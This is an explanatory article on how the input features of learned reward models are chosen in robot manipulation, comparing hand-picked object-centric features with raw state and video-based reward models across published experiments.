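# Choosing the input features of a learned reward function in robot manipulation

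## How a robot learns a reward function and what that function reads

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The robot attempts a task, a rule called the reward function scores the attempt, and the training procedure changes the robot's behaviour so that later attempts score higher. In robot manipulation, where an arm and a hand grasp, lift, stack or pour things, a good reward function is often hard to write down. Since the late 1990s, researchers have therefore worked on learning it from a person's demonstrations of the task or from a person's judgements about which of two attempts went better. A reward function learned this way is called a reward model and is now usually a neural network.

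A reward model can take as input everything the sensors and simulator supply, down to the angle of the robot's elbow, or only a few quantities that bear on the task. A person or an algorithm can choose these inputs. Researchers have defended quite different choices, and the choice can affect how many demonstrations the robot needs and how it behaves when conditions differ from those in training.

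### A robot arm lifting a block

In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Diverse Visuomotor Skills*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated Jaco robot arm on six tabletop tasks. The simplest was to grasp a block and lift it. The arm has six joints and three motorised fingers. The robot sets a velocity for each joint and finger 20 times a second, and an attempt lasts 100 such steps, or five seconds.

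The state is the full description of the situation at one step, including where the block lies, the angle of each joint, and how fast everything is moving. The nine velocities are the action. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action from what it observes, and a trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one attempt. The reward function gives each situation a number, and the robot aims to maximize the sum of these numbers over the trajectory. Later rewards usually count for less, because each is multiplied by a factor γ (gamma), slightly below 1, for every step of delay. Many training methods also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come from a given state. This estimate helps determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

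For lifting a block, Zhu and colleagues could write a reward by hand that is 0 at the start, 0.125 once the gripper reaches the block, and 1 once the block is up. This is easy because the simulator gives the block's exact position and success depends on its height. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as tasks where it is much less clear how to calculate a suitable reward from sensor readings.

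### Raw state, features and masks

The raw state is everything available to the learner. For the block-lifting robot, the arm's sensors supply 24 numbers: a sine and a cosine for each of the six joint angles, six joint velocities, and six numbers for the positions of the fingers. Zhu and colleagues left out the finger velocities because the real robot's readings were too noisy. The camera adds an image of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers. During training, the simulator also supplies the exact position and velocity of the block, which no sensor on the real robot reports directly.

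Some research groups start from a much shorter list. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses 19 numbers for a robot that carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Three numbers give the position of the robot's hand, nine give its orientation, three give the position of the person, three give the position of the laptop, and one gives the height of the table.

A feature is a quantity computed from the raw state, such as the distance from the gripper to the block. It adds no new information, but it makes learning easier. A network that reads only joint angles and block coordinates has to learn the arm's geometry before it can relate the gripper to the block. Object-centric features describe the positions of objects relative to the gripper or to each other, and leave out the joints.

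A feature is task-relevant if the intended reward depends on it, as the reward for lifting a block depends on the block's height. Any other feature is a distractor feature. The elbow angle is a distractor here, but it will tend to correlate with success in the data because the arm has to bend for the block to rise.

The oldest kind of reward model is a weighted sum of named features. For the block it might be

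r(s) = w₁ × (distance from gripper to block) + w₂ × (height of block)

and learning then means finding two numbers, presumably a negative w₁ and a positive w₂. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned a reward of this form for taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from 22 features of a route, among them the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. Such a model can get the weights wrong, but it cannot reward anything that is missing from the list. A neural network on the raw state has thousands of adjustable weights and can in principle represent almost any reward, including absurd ones.

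Ho and Ermon (2016) write in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that imitation generally fails when the set of features is too restrictive, because no reward built from them explains what the expert did. They add that a learner that can choose any possible function easily overfits, fitting accidental details of a finite set of demonstrations as well as the intended behavior. The form of the function and its inputs are separate decisions, though. Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network as the reward model for block lifting, and the only part of the state it takes as input is the position of the block relative to the gripper.

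A mask is a list of ones and zeros, one per input, that marks which inputs are relevant. Hwang and colleagues distinguish two ways to apply it. Explicit masking sets every input marked 0 to zero, so that the reward model never receives it. Implicit masking keeps all the inputs and adds a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = sum, over inputs j marked 0, of | r(s with input j randomly changed) − r(s) |

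This penalty applies whenever changing a supposedly irrelevant input changes the reward. An explicit mask that wrongly zeroes out an input removes it permanently, but with implicit masking, strong enough evidence in the demonstrations can outweigh the penalty.

### Three ways to learn a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers from demonstrations a reward that would explain them. Hwang and colleagues use the version that Ziebart and colleagues introduced, which assumes that people choose a trajectory τ (tau) with a probability that grows exponentially with its total reward R(τ).

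P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A trajectory with a reward of 3 is about seven times as likely as one with a reward of 1, and two trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely. This last property gives "maximum entropy" its name, because the probabilities of trajectories differ only as much as matching the demonstrations requires. Training adjusts the reward function to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, training raises a feature's weight if the demonstrations contain more of that feature than the trajectories predicted by the current reward, and lowers it if they contain less. Training stops when the two match. An arm has far too many possible trajectories to sum over, so Hwang and colleagues estimate Z from a sample.

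That adjustment does not distinguish the features the demonstrator cared about from incidental ones. For example, if elbow height is a feature and the elbow happens to be higher in the demonstrations than in the predicted trajectories, that feature gets a positive weight.

Adversarial imitation, which Ho and Ermon introduced, replaces the reward model with a discriminator D, a classifier that outputs a number between 0 and 1. In the form that Zhu and colleagues use, D should be near 1 for situations from the demonstrations and near 0 for situations that the robot's own policy produced. Training alternates between two updates on the same expression, in which s is the state and a the action:

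average over demonstrations of log D(s, a) + average over the robot's attempts of log(1 − D(s, a))

The discriminator's update makes this expression larger, which sharpens the classification. The policy's update makes it smaller, which means behaving in ways that the discriminator takes for the expert's. In practice the policy learns by ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward

r(s, a) = −log(1 − D(s, a))

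The reward is about 0.1 when D is 0.1, 0.7 when D is 0.5, and 2.3 when D is 0.9; Zhu and colleagues cap it at 10. (In their own paper, Ho and Ermon reverse the labels, so D is high for the robot and log D is a cost to minimize.) Once the robot's situations are indistinguishable from the expert's, D settles at 0.5 and the reward is the same in every situation, so this method learns a reward that changes during training more than a lasting description of the task.

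A reward learned through a discriminator is very sensitive to the discriminator's inputs, since any input that helps to tell robot from expert will shape the reward. For the Jaco arm, a person recorded 30 demonstrations of each task in under half an hour, using a hand-held controller that steered only the robot's hand, while software set the joint angles to match. The patterns in the recorded joint angles therefore come largely from the software, and a discriminator that reads joint angles can reward the robot for reproducing them. Zhu and colleagues removed arm states from the discriminator's inputs after finding that these made it focus on irrelevant aspects of the behaviour.

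Learning from pairwise comparisons needs no demonstrations. Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips of a simulated robot, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better; an answer took three to five seconds on average. The reward model has to predict these answers through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

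where R(A) is the sum of the model's rewards over clip A. Only the difference between the two sums matters, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. A lead of 1 gives clip A a 73% chance of being the preferred one, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training minimises the sum of −log P over the choices people actually made. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step changes nothing as long as the clips are equally long, so the zero point of the reward is arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues simply shifted it to make the average reward zero.

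Earlier work on learning from comparisons had mostly assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-made features, but Christiano and colleagues used a network without such features. Later work has kept the same formula but changed who judges the clips. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) fits Bradley–Terry rewards for a simulated robot arm to the choices of a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text, and compares them with rewards fitted to rankings of groups of clips. A choice between two clips, whether by a person or a model, carries at most one bit of information and does not show which of the many differences between the clips decided it.

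### The policy and the reward model can read different things

In all three methods the reward model passes a single number per step to the training procedure. The policy never receives the reward model's inputs, and nothing requires the two to match. In the block-lifting task of Zhu and colleagues, three networks with three sets of inputs work side by side:

| Network | What it reads | When the robot needs it |
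|---|---|---|
| Policy | Camera image; 24 joint and finger numbers | In training and in use |
| Value function | Positions and velocities of block and arm, from the simulator | In training only |
| Discriminator (reward model) | Position of the block relative to the gripper | In training only |

When the reward model's input leaves out the arm, the policy still senses and controls every joint. The arm also still affects the reward indirectly, because the joint angles determine where the gripper is. However, the model can no longer reward an arm posture for its own sake.

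The value function can benefit from reading more inputs than the reward model. Even if the reward depends only on the gripper and block, the reward half a second from now also depends on how fast the joints are turning now, so a value function that doesn't read the arm's state would predict it badly. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) makes the general case for unequal inputs. Its policy read only camera images, while its value function read the full state of the simulator. This sped up learning considerably, and the trained policy then picked up and pushed blocks on a real robot, where the full state was unavailable. A reward model can also read quantities taken directly from the simulator if training stays there, but training on a real robot requires a way to measure them.

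### Why many rewards fit the same demonstrations

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) already treated as a key difficulty the fact that any observed behaviour is the best possible under many different reward functions. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good.

More data of the same kind does not cure this. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards remain indistinguishable even with infinitely many demonstrations. One family comes from potential shaping. Take any quantity Φ (phi) that depends on the state, and add to the reward at each step

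γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Let Φ be the height of the elbow. The robot then gets a bonus for raising its elbow and a penalty for lowering it. Over a whole trajectory, the bonuses and penalties cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting posture, which no action can change. The best way to lift the block therefore does not change, and one cannot tell from demonstrations whether the reward includes the elbow term.

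The ambiguity between reward functions with the same average reward is harmless if the goal is only a good policy, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a unique reward is often unnecessary. It matters when the reward is moved to a new setting. Suppose a block slips from the robot's fingers half the time in the training simulator. A reward of 1 for holding it and 0 for dropping it averages 0.5 per grasp, and so does a reward of 0 for holding and 1 for dropping. The behaviour of an expert who responds to averages fits both. On a robot whose grip holds 90% of the time, the averages become 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new environment responds differently to the robot's actions, the demonstrations place essentially no limit on the average reward. Their proof requires a reward that depends on the outcome of an action as well as on the state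 and the action.

In theory, comparisons do better, because they can fully determine the reward for everything that can happen in the environment. This requires unlimited comparisons between fragments of any length, and human errors that follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. In practice, there are only hundreds or thousands of comparisons, and people's errors do not follow the formula.

In practice, the shortage of data probably causes more problems than these limits. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, a person guides a robot arm in a curve around a laptop, passing close to someone at the table. The person guiding it may have wanted the robot to avoid the laptop, to stay near the human, to do both, or to move in curves. The demonstration fits each of these goals, so a reward function learned from it may rely on a link between an input and the training data that fails in other situations,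 which is called a spurious correlation. The worst outcome is what *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) calls reward misidentification, where a reward model predicts held-out labels well but still produces bad behaviour when a robot maximises it.

Varied data can help identify the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments can recover it up to a constant, at least for experts who behave somewhat randomly, as in the maximum-entropy model. But demonstrations take a person's time, and few people will record them in a dozen kitchens. Restricting the inputs takes less work. If a reward model's only input is the block's position relative to the gripper, it cannot contain an elbow term, whatever the demonstrations show, so rewards that differ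 only in how they treat the elbow become the same reward.

The same restriction can remove information that the reward needs. The block's position relative to the gripper is practically the same whether the fingers hold the block on the table or in the air, so a discriminator that receives only this position can hardly reward the lift. Zhu and colleagues could still use the restriction because they gave the discriminator's reward only half the weight and gave the other half to their hand-written reward, which rewarded the lift directly.

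## The case for choosing the inputs by hand

The case for hand-picked inputs is mostly practical. For a typical manipulation task, a designer can name the quantities that matter in a few minutes: where the objects are, how they are positioned relative to each other, and how far the gripper is from them. Zhu and colleagues found such features intuitive to specify. Naming them is much less work than recording more demonstrations, and a reward model with six inputs can go wrong in fewer ways than one with sixty.

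Designers of the linear reward models of the 2000s had to choose the features by hand, and each extra feature added a weight to fit from the same few demonstrations. Theoretical bounds on the number of demonstrations needed also grow with the number of features. Neural networks made choosing by hand optional. But about a year after Ho and Ermon introduced adversarial imitation, researchers trying the method on complicated bodies and noisy demonstrations went back to it.

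### Hiding the body from the discriminator

In *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation* (2017), Merel, Tassa and colleagues gave the discriminator fewer inputs than the policy. They began with easy cases, in which the demonstrations came from a policy trained in the same simulator. For a two-legged walker, a discriminator that received only states worked as well as one that also received actions. This makes sense because, when every joint has a motor, two successive states largely reveal the action between them.

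They then trained a two-link arm to follow a target that jumped every second. The policy received all joint angles and velocities, but the discriminator received only the vector from the tip of the arm to the target. The arm learned about as well as with a discriminator that received everything, so the omitted inputs were neither necessary nor harmful here. The same vector also let a three-link arm learn from the two-link arm's demonstrations.

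Merel and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with 56 motorised joint angles to imitate less than 30 seconds of recorded human walking. When the discriminator received all of the policy's inputs, the humanoid's arms, and to a lesser extent its legs, moved in an unnaturally jerky way. The researchers blame the recordings, which came from a different body and included physically impossible moments, with limbs floating or passing through things. They also suspect that small errors in the joint angles add up along the chain from torso to hand.

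They therefore limited the discriminator's inputs to the body's velocity and rotation and the vectors from the pelvis to the hands, feet and head. Judged by eye, the walking improved dramatically. But they changed the policy's inputs at the same time, so the discriminator's shorter list may not account for all of the improvement.

Together, these experiments suggest that hiding inputs helps most when the demonstrations contain patterns that the robot cannot or should not reproduce. Demonstrations for a robot arm often contain such patterns, for example the software-generated joint angles of the Jaco arm.

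### Six tasks on a simulated arm

Zhu and colleagues, Merel among them, carried the idea over to manipulation. They used the same networks and training algorithm for all six of their tasks. The policy's inputs were always those described for block lifting, while the discriminator received a short list of object-centric features that depended on the task:

| Task | Length of an attempt | What the discriminator received |
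|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 5 s | Gripper to block |
| Stack one block on another | 25 s | Gripper to each block |
| Clear two blocks off the table | 50 s | Position of each block; gripper to each block |
| Clear a toy car and a box off the table | 25 s | Position of car and box; gripper to each |
| Pour small spheres from a mug into a container | 25 s | Position of mug; gripper to mug; mug to container |
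| Sort toy planes and cars into two boxes | 50 s | Gripper to nearest plane; gripper to nearest car |

Each entry is a position or a displacement in three dimensions, so the lists contain between 3 and 12 numbers. Every list includes the displacement from the gripper to an object, which leaves the hand only partly hidden from the discriminator. The discriminator can still reward the robot for bringing its hand to where the demonstrator's hand was.

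Some of the lists leave out things the task depends on. The sorting list doesn't include the boxes, so the imitation reward cannot depend on whether a plane went into the right box. The pouring list includes the mug's position but not its tilt. As in block lifting, the hand-written half of the reward made up for these omissions, in this case by counting the correctly sorted toys and the spheres that reached the container. The discriminator mainly had to guide the robot towards the objects and through the motion.

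With both the imitation reward and the hand-written reward, the robot learned all six tasks and failed only occasionally. With the imitation reward alone, it did worse than with the hand-written reward alone on every task except pouring. So even with hand-picked inputs, the reward learned from 30 demonstrations was not good enough by itself. Zhu and colleagues also ran two of the policies on a real Jaco arm without further training on it. The arm lifted the block in 16 of 25 trials and stacked the blocks in 7 of 20.

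### What happened when the arm came back in

The direct evidence for the mask comes from block stacking. Zhu and colleagues changed one component of the method at a time. Some of the resulting agents learned to stack, with average returns (total reward per attempt) above 400, while others learned only to lift, with returns between 200 and 300. The agent whose discriminator received the full arm state learned only to lift, as did the agents trained on only one half of the reward and an agent whose value function took camera images as input.

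A lifted block earns 0.25 per step, or at most 125 over the 500 steps of an attempt, so the lower averages must include something else. Perhaps some attempts started from a demonstration in which the blocks were already stacked. The gap between the groups is still large, and for this task it supports the designers' claim that including the arm's state hurt performance.

The result still comes from a single task. The comparison also adds the whole arm state at once, so it doesn't show whether the joint angles, their velocities or the fingers caused the harm. In the same ablation, including the robot's actions in the discriminator's input made little difference, although the actions are the commanded velocities of all nine joints and fingers and therefore contain a good deal of information about the arm. It is unclear why the arm's state would be harmful when its commands are not.

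Zhu and colleagues also write that their method is not very sensitive to exactly which object-centric features are chosen, as long as they carry enough information about the task. The argument depends heavily on this claim, because picking features by hand takes little effort only if a rough list will do. But they report no test in which they varied the list, and the ablation compares one good list with one bad one.

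They say the approach needs only limited prior knowledge and balances this well against the range of tasks it can handle. That seems fair for training in simulation, but on a real robot someone would have to track the objects throughout the demonstrations and the robot's attempts.

### How a distractor takes over the reward

A small calculation shows how an irrelevant input can do so much damage. Take all the frames that look the same to the discriminator, and suppose they make up a share pE of the expert's frames and a share pA of the robot's (the agent's). For these frames the discriminator's training objective is

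pE × log D + pA × log(1 − D)

which is largest at D = pE / (pE + pA). The reward −log(1 − D) then equals log(1 + pE/pA). It depends only on how much more common such frames are in the demonstrations than in the robot's attempts, and whether they have anything to do with the task makes no difference.

Suppose the expert and the robot lift the block equally often, but the expert steered cautiously, so the arm is slow in 90% of the expert's frames and only 20% of the robot's. For slow frames, D is 0.9/1.1, or 0.82, and the reward is 1.70. For fast frames, D is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, and the reward is 0.12. The robot can therefore earn about fourteen times as much reward per frame by slowing down. If the designer masks the arm's speed, all these frames look alike, so D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 everywhere.

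It gets worse when the robot still has to learn the task. Let the expert hold the block in the air in 80% of frames and the robot in 10%, with the same speeds as before and no link between speed and lifting:

| Frame | Share of expert's frames | Share of robot's frames | Reward | Reward with speed masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, block lifted | 72% | 2% | 3.61 | 2.20 |
| Fast, block lifted | 8% | 8% | 0.69 | 2.20 |
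| Slow, block on table | 18% | 18% | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Fast, block on table | 2% | 72% | 0.03 | 0.20 |

A robot that lifts the block quickly gets exactly the same reward as one that moves slowly and leaves the block on the table. Slowing down is much easier to learn than grasping, so the robot will probably learn it first. Masking the speed makes lifting the only way to get more reward.

In principle the distraction is temporary. Once the robot is also slow in 90% of its frames, speed no longer separates it from the expert, and an ideal discriminator can reward only the lifting. In practice the robot may run out of training time first, or it may be unable to match the expert's movements, in which case the distractor keeps affecting the reward. Something like this may have kept the unmasked stacking agent from getting past lifting, but this is a guess, because the ablation reports only returns.

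The calculation also shows the risk in masking. If the object were a full cup of coffee, moving slowly would be part of the task, and the same mask would make spilling free. The designer has to know which case applies. (A method called TRAIL tries to stop the discriminator from using distractors without anyone having to name them.)

*KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark built on a table game in which players use pegs to knock a ball into a goal, may contain a real instance of this problem. The discriminator received both the state and the action. Training looked stable, but the robot mostly drifted to the centre of the board and waited. Its goals ratio was 1.14, hardly better than the 1.05 of a policy that simply copied the expert's actions.

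To find out what the discriminator had learned, the researchers took frames from the expert's play and changed only the distance between peg and ball. The output stayed between 0.50 and 0.52. Under the reward formula above, this gives rewards between 0.69 and 0.73, so getting to the ball earned almost no extra reward. The researchers suggest that the discriminator may have distinguished expert from robot by the size of their actions alone, but they don't present this as the proven cause of the poor play.

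### Robots that walk and handle objects

Much of the recent work with hand-picked discriminator inputs concerns robots that have legs as well as arms. It builds on *AMP* (adversarial motion priors, 2021), a method for animating simulated characters. Its discriminator compares short pieces of motion with recorded ones and supplies a "style" reward for moving naturally, while a separate reward covers the task. *AMP* calls the choice of the discriminator's features "vital", but its list is almost the reverse of the one for the Jaco arm. It includes the rotation and velocity of every joint, the positions of the hands and feet, and the movement of the pelvis, and leaves out everything specific to the task.

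The two lists are consistent, because which inputs are distractors depends on which part of the reward the discriminator is supposed to supply. When it is meant to reward natural movement, the joints are task-relevant, and information about objects would only tie the reward to one task. If that information is left out, the same recordings can be used for many tasks without being annotated.

When a legged robot also manipulates objects, the designer may want only part of its body to imitate demonstrations, leaving the rest free. Das, Byrd and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Partial Motion Imitation for Learning Cart Pushing with Legged Manipulators*, using a simulated four-legged robot with an arm on its back that had to push a child's shopping cart. They trained a policy to walk over rough ground without a cart and used its movements as the demonstrations. For cart pushing, they combined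 a hand-written task reward with a style reward from a discriminator.

One version of the discriminator received the state of the whole robot, and another received only the rotation of the trunk and the positions and velocities of the leg joints. Das and colleagues then moved the trained policies to a second simulator with different physics. The survival rate is the share of attempts that the robot got through without a failure that ended the attempt early:

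| Discriminator's input | Survival in the training simulator | Survival in the second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| No discriminator, task reward only | 96.8% | 63.6% |
| Whole robot | 97.2% | 31.6% |
| Trunk and legs only | 99.9% | 94.4% |

In the training simulator, the choice of inputs hardly seems to matter. Outside it, the policy trained with the whole-robot discriminator did far worse than the one trained with the restricted discriminator, which doesn't see the arm, and worse even than the one trained with no discriminator. It had learned to keep the arm close to the trunk, as in the walking demonstrations, and the gripper slipped off the handle. This is probably the clearest published benefit of hiding the arm, and an evaluation in the training simulator alone would have missed most of it.

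It is also an unusually favourable case, because the demonstrations showed a robot without a cart, so their arm postures were wrong for the new task. For the Jaco arm, by contrast, the demonstrator's arm was at least performing the right task. With the restricted discriminator, the robot also followed turning commands slightly less accurately in the training simulator than with either alternative. All of these results come from simulation.

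Designers can also leave out too much. In *PhysHSI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot to carry boxes, sit on chairs, lie down on beds and stand up again. Their discriminator receives 57 numbers, including 29 joint angles and 3 numbers for the object's position. When they trained without the object information, the success rate fell from 79% to 55% for carrying a box and from 91% to 72% for sitting down, averaged over five training runs.

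Wang and colleagues explain the drop by arguing that the discriminator needs the object's position to identify which phase of the task the robot is in. The demonstrations show walking when the box is far away, and show the box centred between the hands once the robot carries it. Without the position, the discriminator cannot distinguish a good walk towards the box from a good walk past it. Some of the drop may have another cause, though, because Wang and colleagues also used the object information to set up the starting positions for training.

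Those three numbers took work to obtain because the motion recordings contained people but no objects. Wang and colleagues marked by hand the frames in which a person would pick up or put down the box, and placed an imaginary box midway between the hands for the frames in between. They acknowledge that this does not scale to large collections of motion data. A feature that is easy to name may still be hard to supply for every frame of the demonstrations.

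### Success classifiers on real robots

A real robot usually has no simulator state to select from, so designers choose cameras instead. They commonly train a success classifier, a reward model that estimates from the current camera images whether the task is done. The robot gets a reward of 1 when the estimate passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Unlike a discriminator, the classifier normally stays fixed while the policy learns.

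In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) pick the cameras that suit each task and crop the images to the area of interest. They steer the robot by hand to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. The resulting classifier's accuracy on test images is generally above 95%. The policy can also receive the position and velocity of the robot's hand, the forces on it and the state of the gripper, none of which goes into the classifier.

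Trained with these rewards and a person's corrections, the robot reached a 100% success rate on tasks such as inserting a memory card into a motherboard and fitting a timing belt onto pulleys. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the belt took 6. Cropped images are enough for a useful reward on such tasks.

Several systems from 2026 make much the same choice:

- *PAKT* (2026) trains a robot arm to insert parts. Its policy receives two wrist cameras and the position and velocity of the hand, while the classifier receives only the wrist-camera images that matter for the task.
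- *LAMP* (2026) trains a robot hand with a classifier that receives a front view and a wrist view, cropped differently for each task, and no joint readings.
- *WoVR+* (2026) uses images from the head and both wrists of a two-armed robot. The classifier gets no actions, joint readings or earlier images, although the policy receives 14 numbers describing the arms and grippers.

These classifiers don't receive the arm's sensor readings, but the arm can still appear in their images. A wrist camera also moves with the hand, so its image shows where an object is relative to the gripper, much like the displacement in the Jaco experiments. In both cases, the reward model's input still contains information about the hand's position relative to the object.

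A plausible reason to leave out readings such as the height of the robot's hand is that a classifier could learn to rely on them. The hand ends up at nearly the same height every time the robot successfully inserts a part. A classifier that relied on this height would reward the robot for reaching it even with the part tilted or in the wrong slot. Images allow similar mistakes, since a half-inserted part looks much like a fully inserted one.

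*PAKT* addresses this in its training data. The roughly 3,000 failure images for each task deliberately include incomplete insertions, crooked parts and, for memory cards, contact with the wrong slot. According to the paper, these examples reduce false positives and make the reward considerably more reliable. The trained policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of their final trials. But the experiments compare different controllers and ways of manually guiding the robot, all with image-based classifiers, so they do not show whether adding the position of the robot's hand would have made the reward worse.

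## The case for giving the reward model everything

Choosing a reward model's inputs by hand requires knowing in advance what the task depends on. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2022) considers this impossible for most real-world tasks, even for experts. Leaving out an input can also mislead the model. Suppose a person guides a mug around a power cable next to a laptop, and the inputs include the laptop's position but not the cable's. The model will then learn a reward for avoiding the laptop. A larger network would not fix this, because it still would not receive the cable's position.

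Lists are also specific to a task. Zhu and colleagues needed six lists for six tabletop tasks, which is manageable in a laboratory but not for a robot that should follow any instruction. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the work of designing rewards by hand grows with every task such a robot takes on. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the listed quantities are usually noisy, incomplete or missing outside simulators and instrumented laboratories.

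For some tasks, it is hard to list the features that the reward should depend on. A few positions can't describe how neatly a robot has folded a towel, for example. A network that receives images can in principle learn a suitable measure, including one no designer would have thought of.

### From raw state to video

Deep inverse reinforcement learning dropped the feature list around 2016. In guided cost learning, Finn, Levine and Abbeel kept the maximum-entropy idea but replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network. They trained a policy alongside the reward and used the policy's attempts to estimate Z, the sum over all possible trajectories. In each round, they raised the reward of the demonstrations relative to those attempts and then improved the policy.

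Bobu and colleagues point out that the network has to learn both the features and their weights from the same demonstrations, so it needs a large and varied set of them, and more as the number of inputs grows. The learned reward also often fails in situations far from the demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues propose having people teach the features separately, while most recent work on raw inputs uses data from outside the task.

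Much of that data comes from pretraining. Starting in 2022, researchers used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to score how well a camera image fits a description of the goal. This requires no robot data, but Zhang and colleagues regard the score as a rough prior that often needs thresholds or rescaling before it can serve as a reward. Newer systems fine-tune a vision-language model on robot videos.

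The survey calls many of these systems progress reward models because they estimate how far a task has advanced. It sorts them by how they represent the current situation (one image, a video, a comparison of two moments, or simulator variables), how they receive the goal, and what they output. Most take the goal as an instruction in words. Video helps because a single image can be ambiguous. For example, a robot picking up the second of three identical cups looks much like one picking up the first.

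"Everything" therefore means something different here than it did for the Jaco arm. The two models described below receive everything the camera shows, including the arm, the table and any objects irrelevant to the task, but no joint angles. The instruction replaces the designer's choice of what matters, and the network has to find the named objects in the image and disregard the rest. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining video with joint readings, force and touch to capture small events such as an unstable grasp.

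### RoboReward

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a model that takes an instruction and a video of the whole attempt and returns a grade from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). They chose grades after simulation experiments in which policies improved faster with a learned progress score than with a learned yes-or-no verdict.

Their main source was Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 types of robot. They took at most 1,200 episodes from each of its datasets, all of them successes. A model trained only on these could give every video a 5, so Lee and colleagues made failures out of successes in two ways:

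- They kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot earns partial credit for "place pepper in the shelf" and none for "clean the pot".
- They kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that the task remains unfinished.

They added attempts from RoboArena, where people had scored real successes and failures of robot policies, for a total of 45,072 training examples. They fine-tuned the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, but froze the part that processes images. The visual features therefore come entirely from general pretraining, and only the layers that combine them with the text are trained on robot data.

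The test set contains 2,831 human-checked examples whose instructions did not appear in training. The larger model's grades were off by 0.665 on average, against 0.892 for the same model before fine-tuning and 0.691 for GPT-5 mini, the best of the general-purpose models. The error varied widely between robots and was 1.394 on videos of a two-armed xArm robot.

Lee and colleagues also trained the smaller model without the artificial failures:

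| Training data | Average error, all test videos | Average error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The artificial failures helped a great deal overall but didn't help on RoboArena, where the failures occurred naturally. Lee and colleagues infer that natural failures from a single type of robot are too narrow to teach a general model. That is plausible, but the rest of the test set includes failures made by the same relabelling and cutting as the training data, so some of the gain may come from learning to recognise failures made this way.

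The policy experiments are more convincing. A WidowX arm started with a pretrained policy and improved its performance with DSRL, which leaves the policy unchanged and learns which noise to feed into it. Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50% with rewards from the larger reward model and to 75% with rewards from a person. Success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80% with the model's rewards and to 90% with the person's. With rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model for robotics, success reached only 10% on the first task and 45% on the second. Each figure comes from 20 trials. The designers picked no features for either task, and neither task appeared in the reward model's training data.

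### Robometer

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, score the attempt after every frame. Their model, also built on Qwen3-VL, receives an instruction and eight frames of video. For each frame it estimates progress between 0 and 1 and the probability that the task is complete. In training it can also receive a second video and predict which of the two shows the better attempt. The training objective is

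loss = progress loss + success loss + preference loss

In a successful demonstration, the progress target for frame t out of T is t/T, so it is 0.5 halfway through. The model assigns a probability to each of ten progress levels, and the progress loss is small when most of the probability is near the target. The success target is 0 for every frame except the last. The preference loss is −log P(better video), as in learning from comparisons, except that the network outputs P directly instead of computing it from two sums of rewards.

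The comparisons make failed attempts usable, because it is hard to say how much progress a failed attempt has made at each moment but easy to say that a success was better. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also compare videos of different tasks under one instruction, setting the progress target to 0 for the wrong task, and compare normal videos with partly rewound ones. Their training set contains more than a million trajectories from people and 21 types of robot.

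For testing, they recorded 976 new trajectories at three institutions, with varied camera angles and six bodies (counting human hands), three of which were absent from training. They measured whether the final scores put failed, mediocre and successful attempts at a task in the right order, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation:

| Model | Ordering score |
|---|---|
| Robometer, progress labels only | 0.31 |
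| With comparisons added | 0.54 |
| With failed attempts added as well | 0.64 |
| Same objectives, smaller network without the pretrained vision-language model | 0.01 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.50 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.47 |

Those who favor giving the reward model every input rely on varied training data to counter spurious correlations. If irrelevant details vary enough across robots, rooms and failed attempts, they stop predicting the label, and the model is less likely to rely on them. The network without pretraining scored lowest, which suggests that a million trajectories are not enough on their own, although that network was also much smaller.

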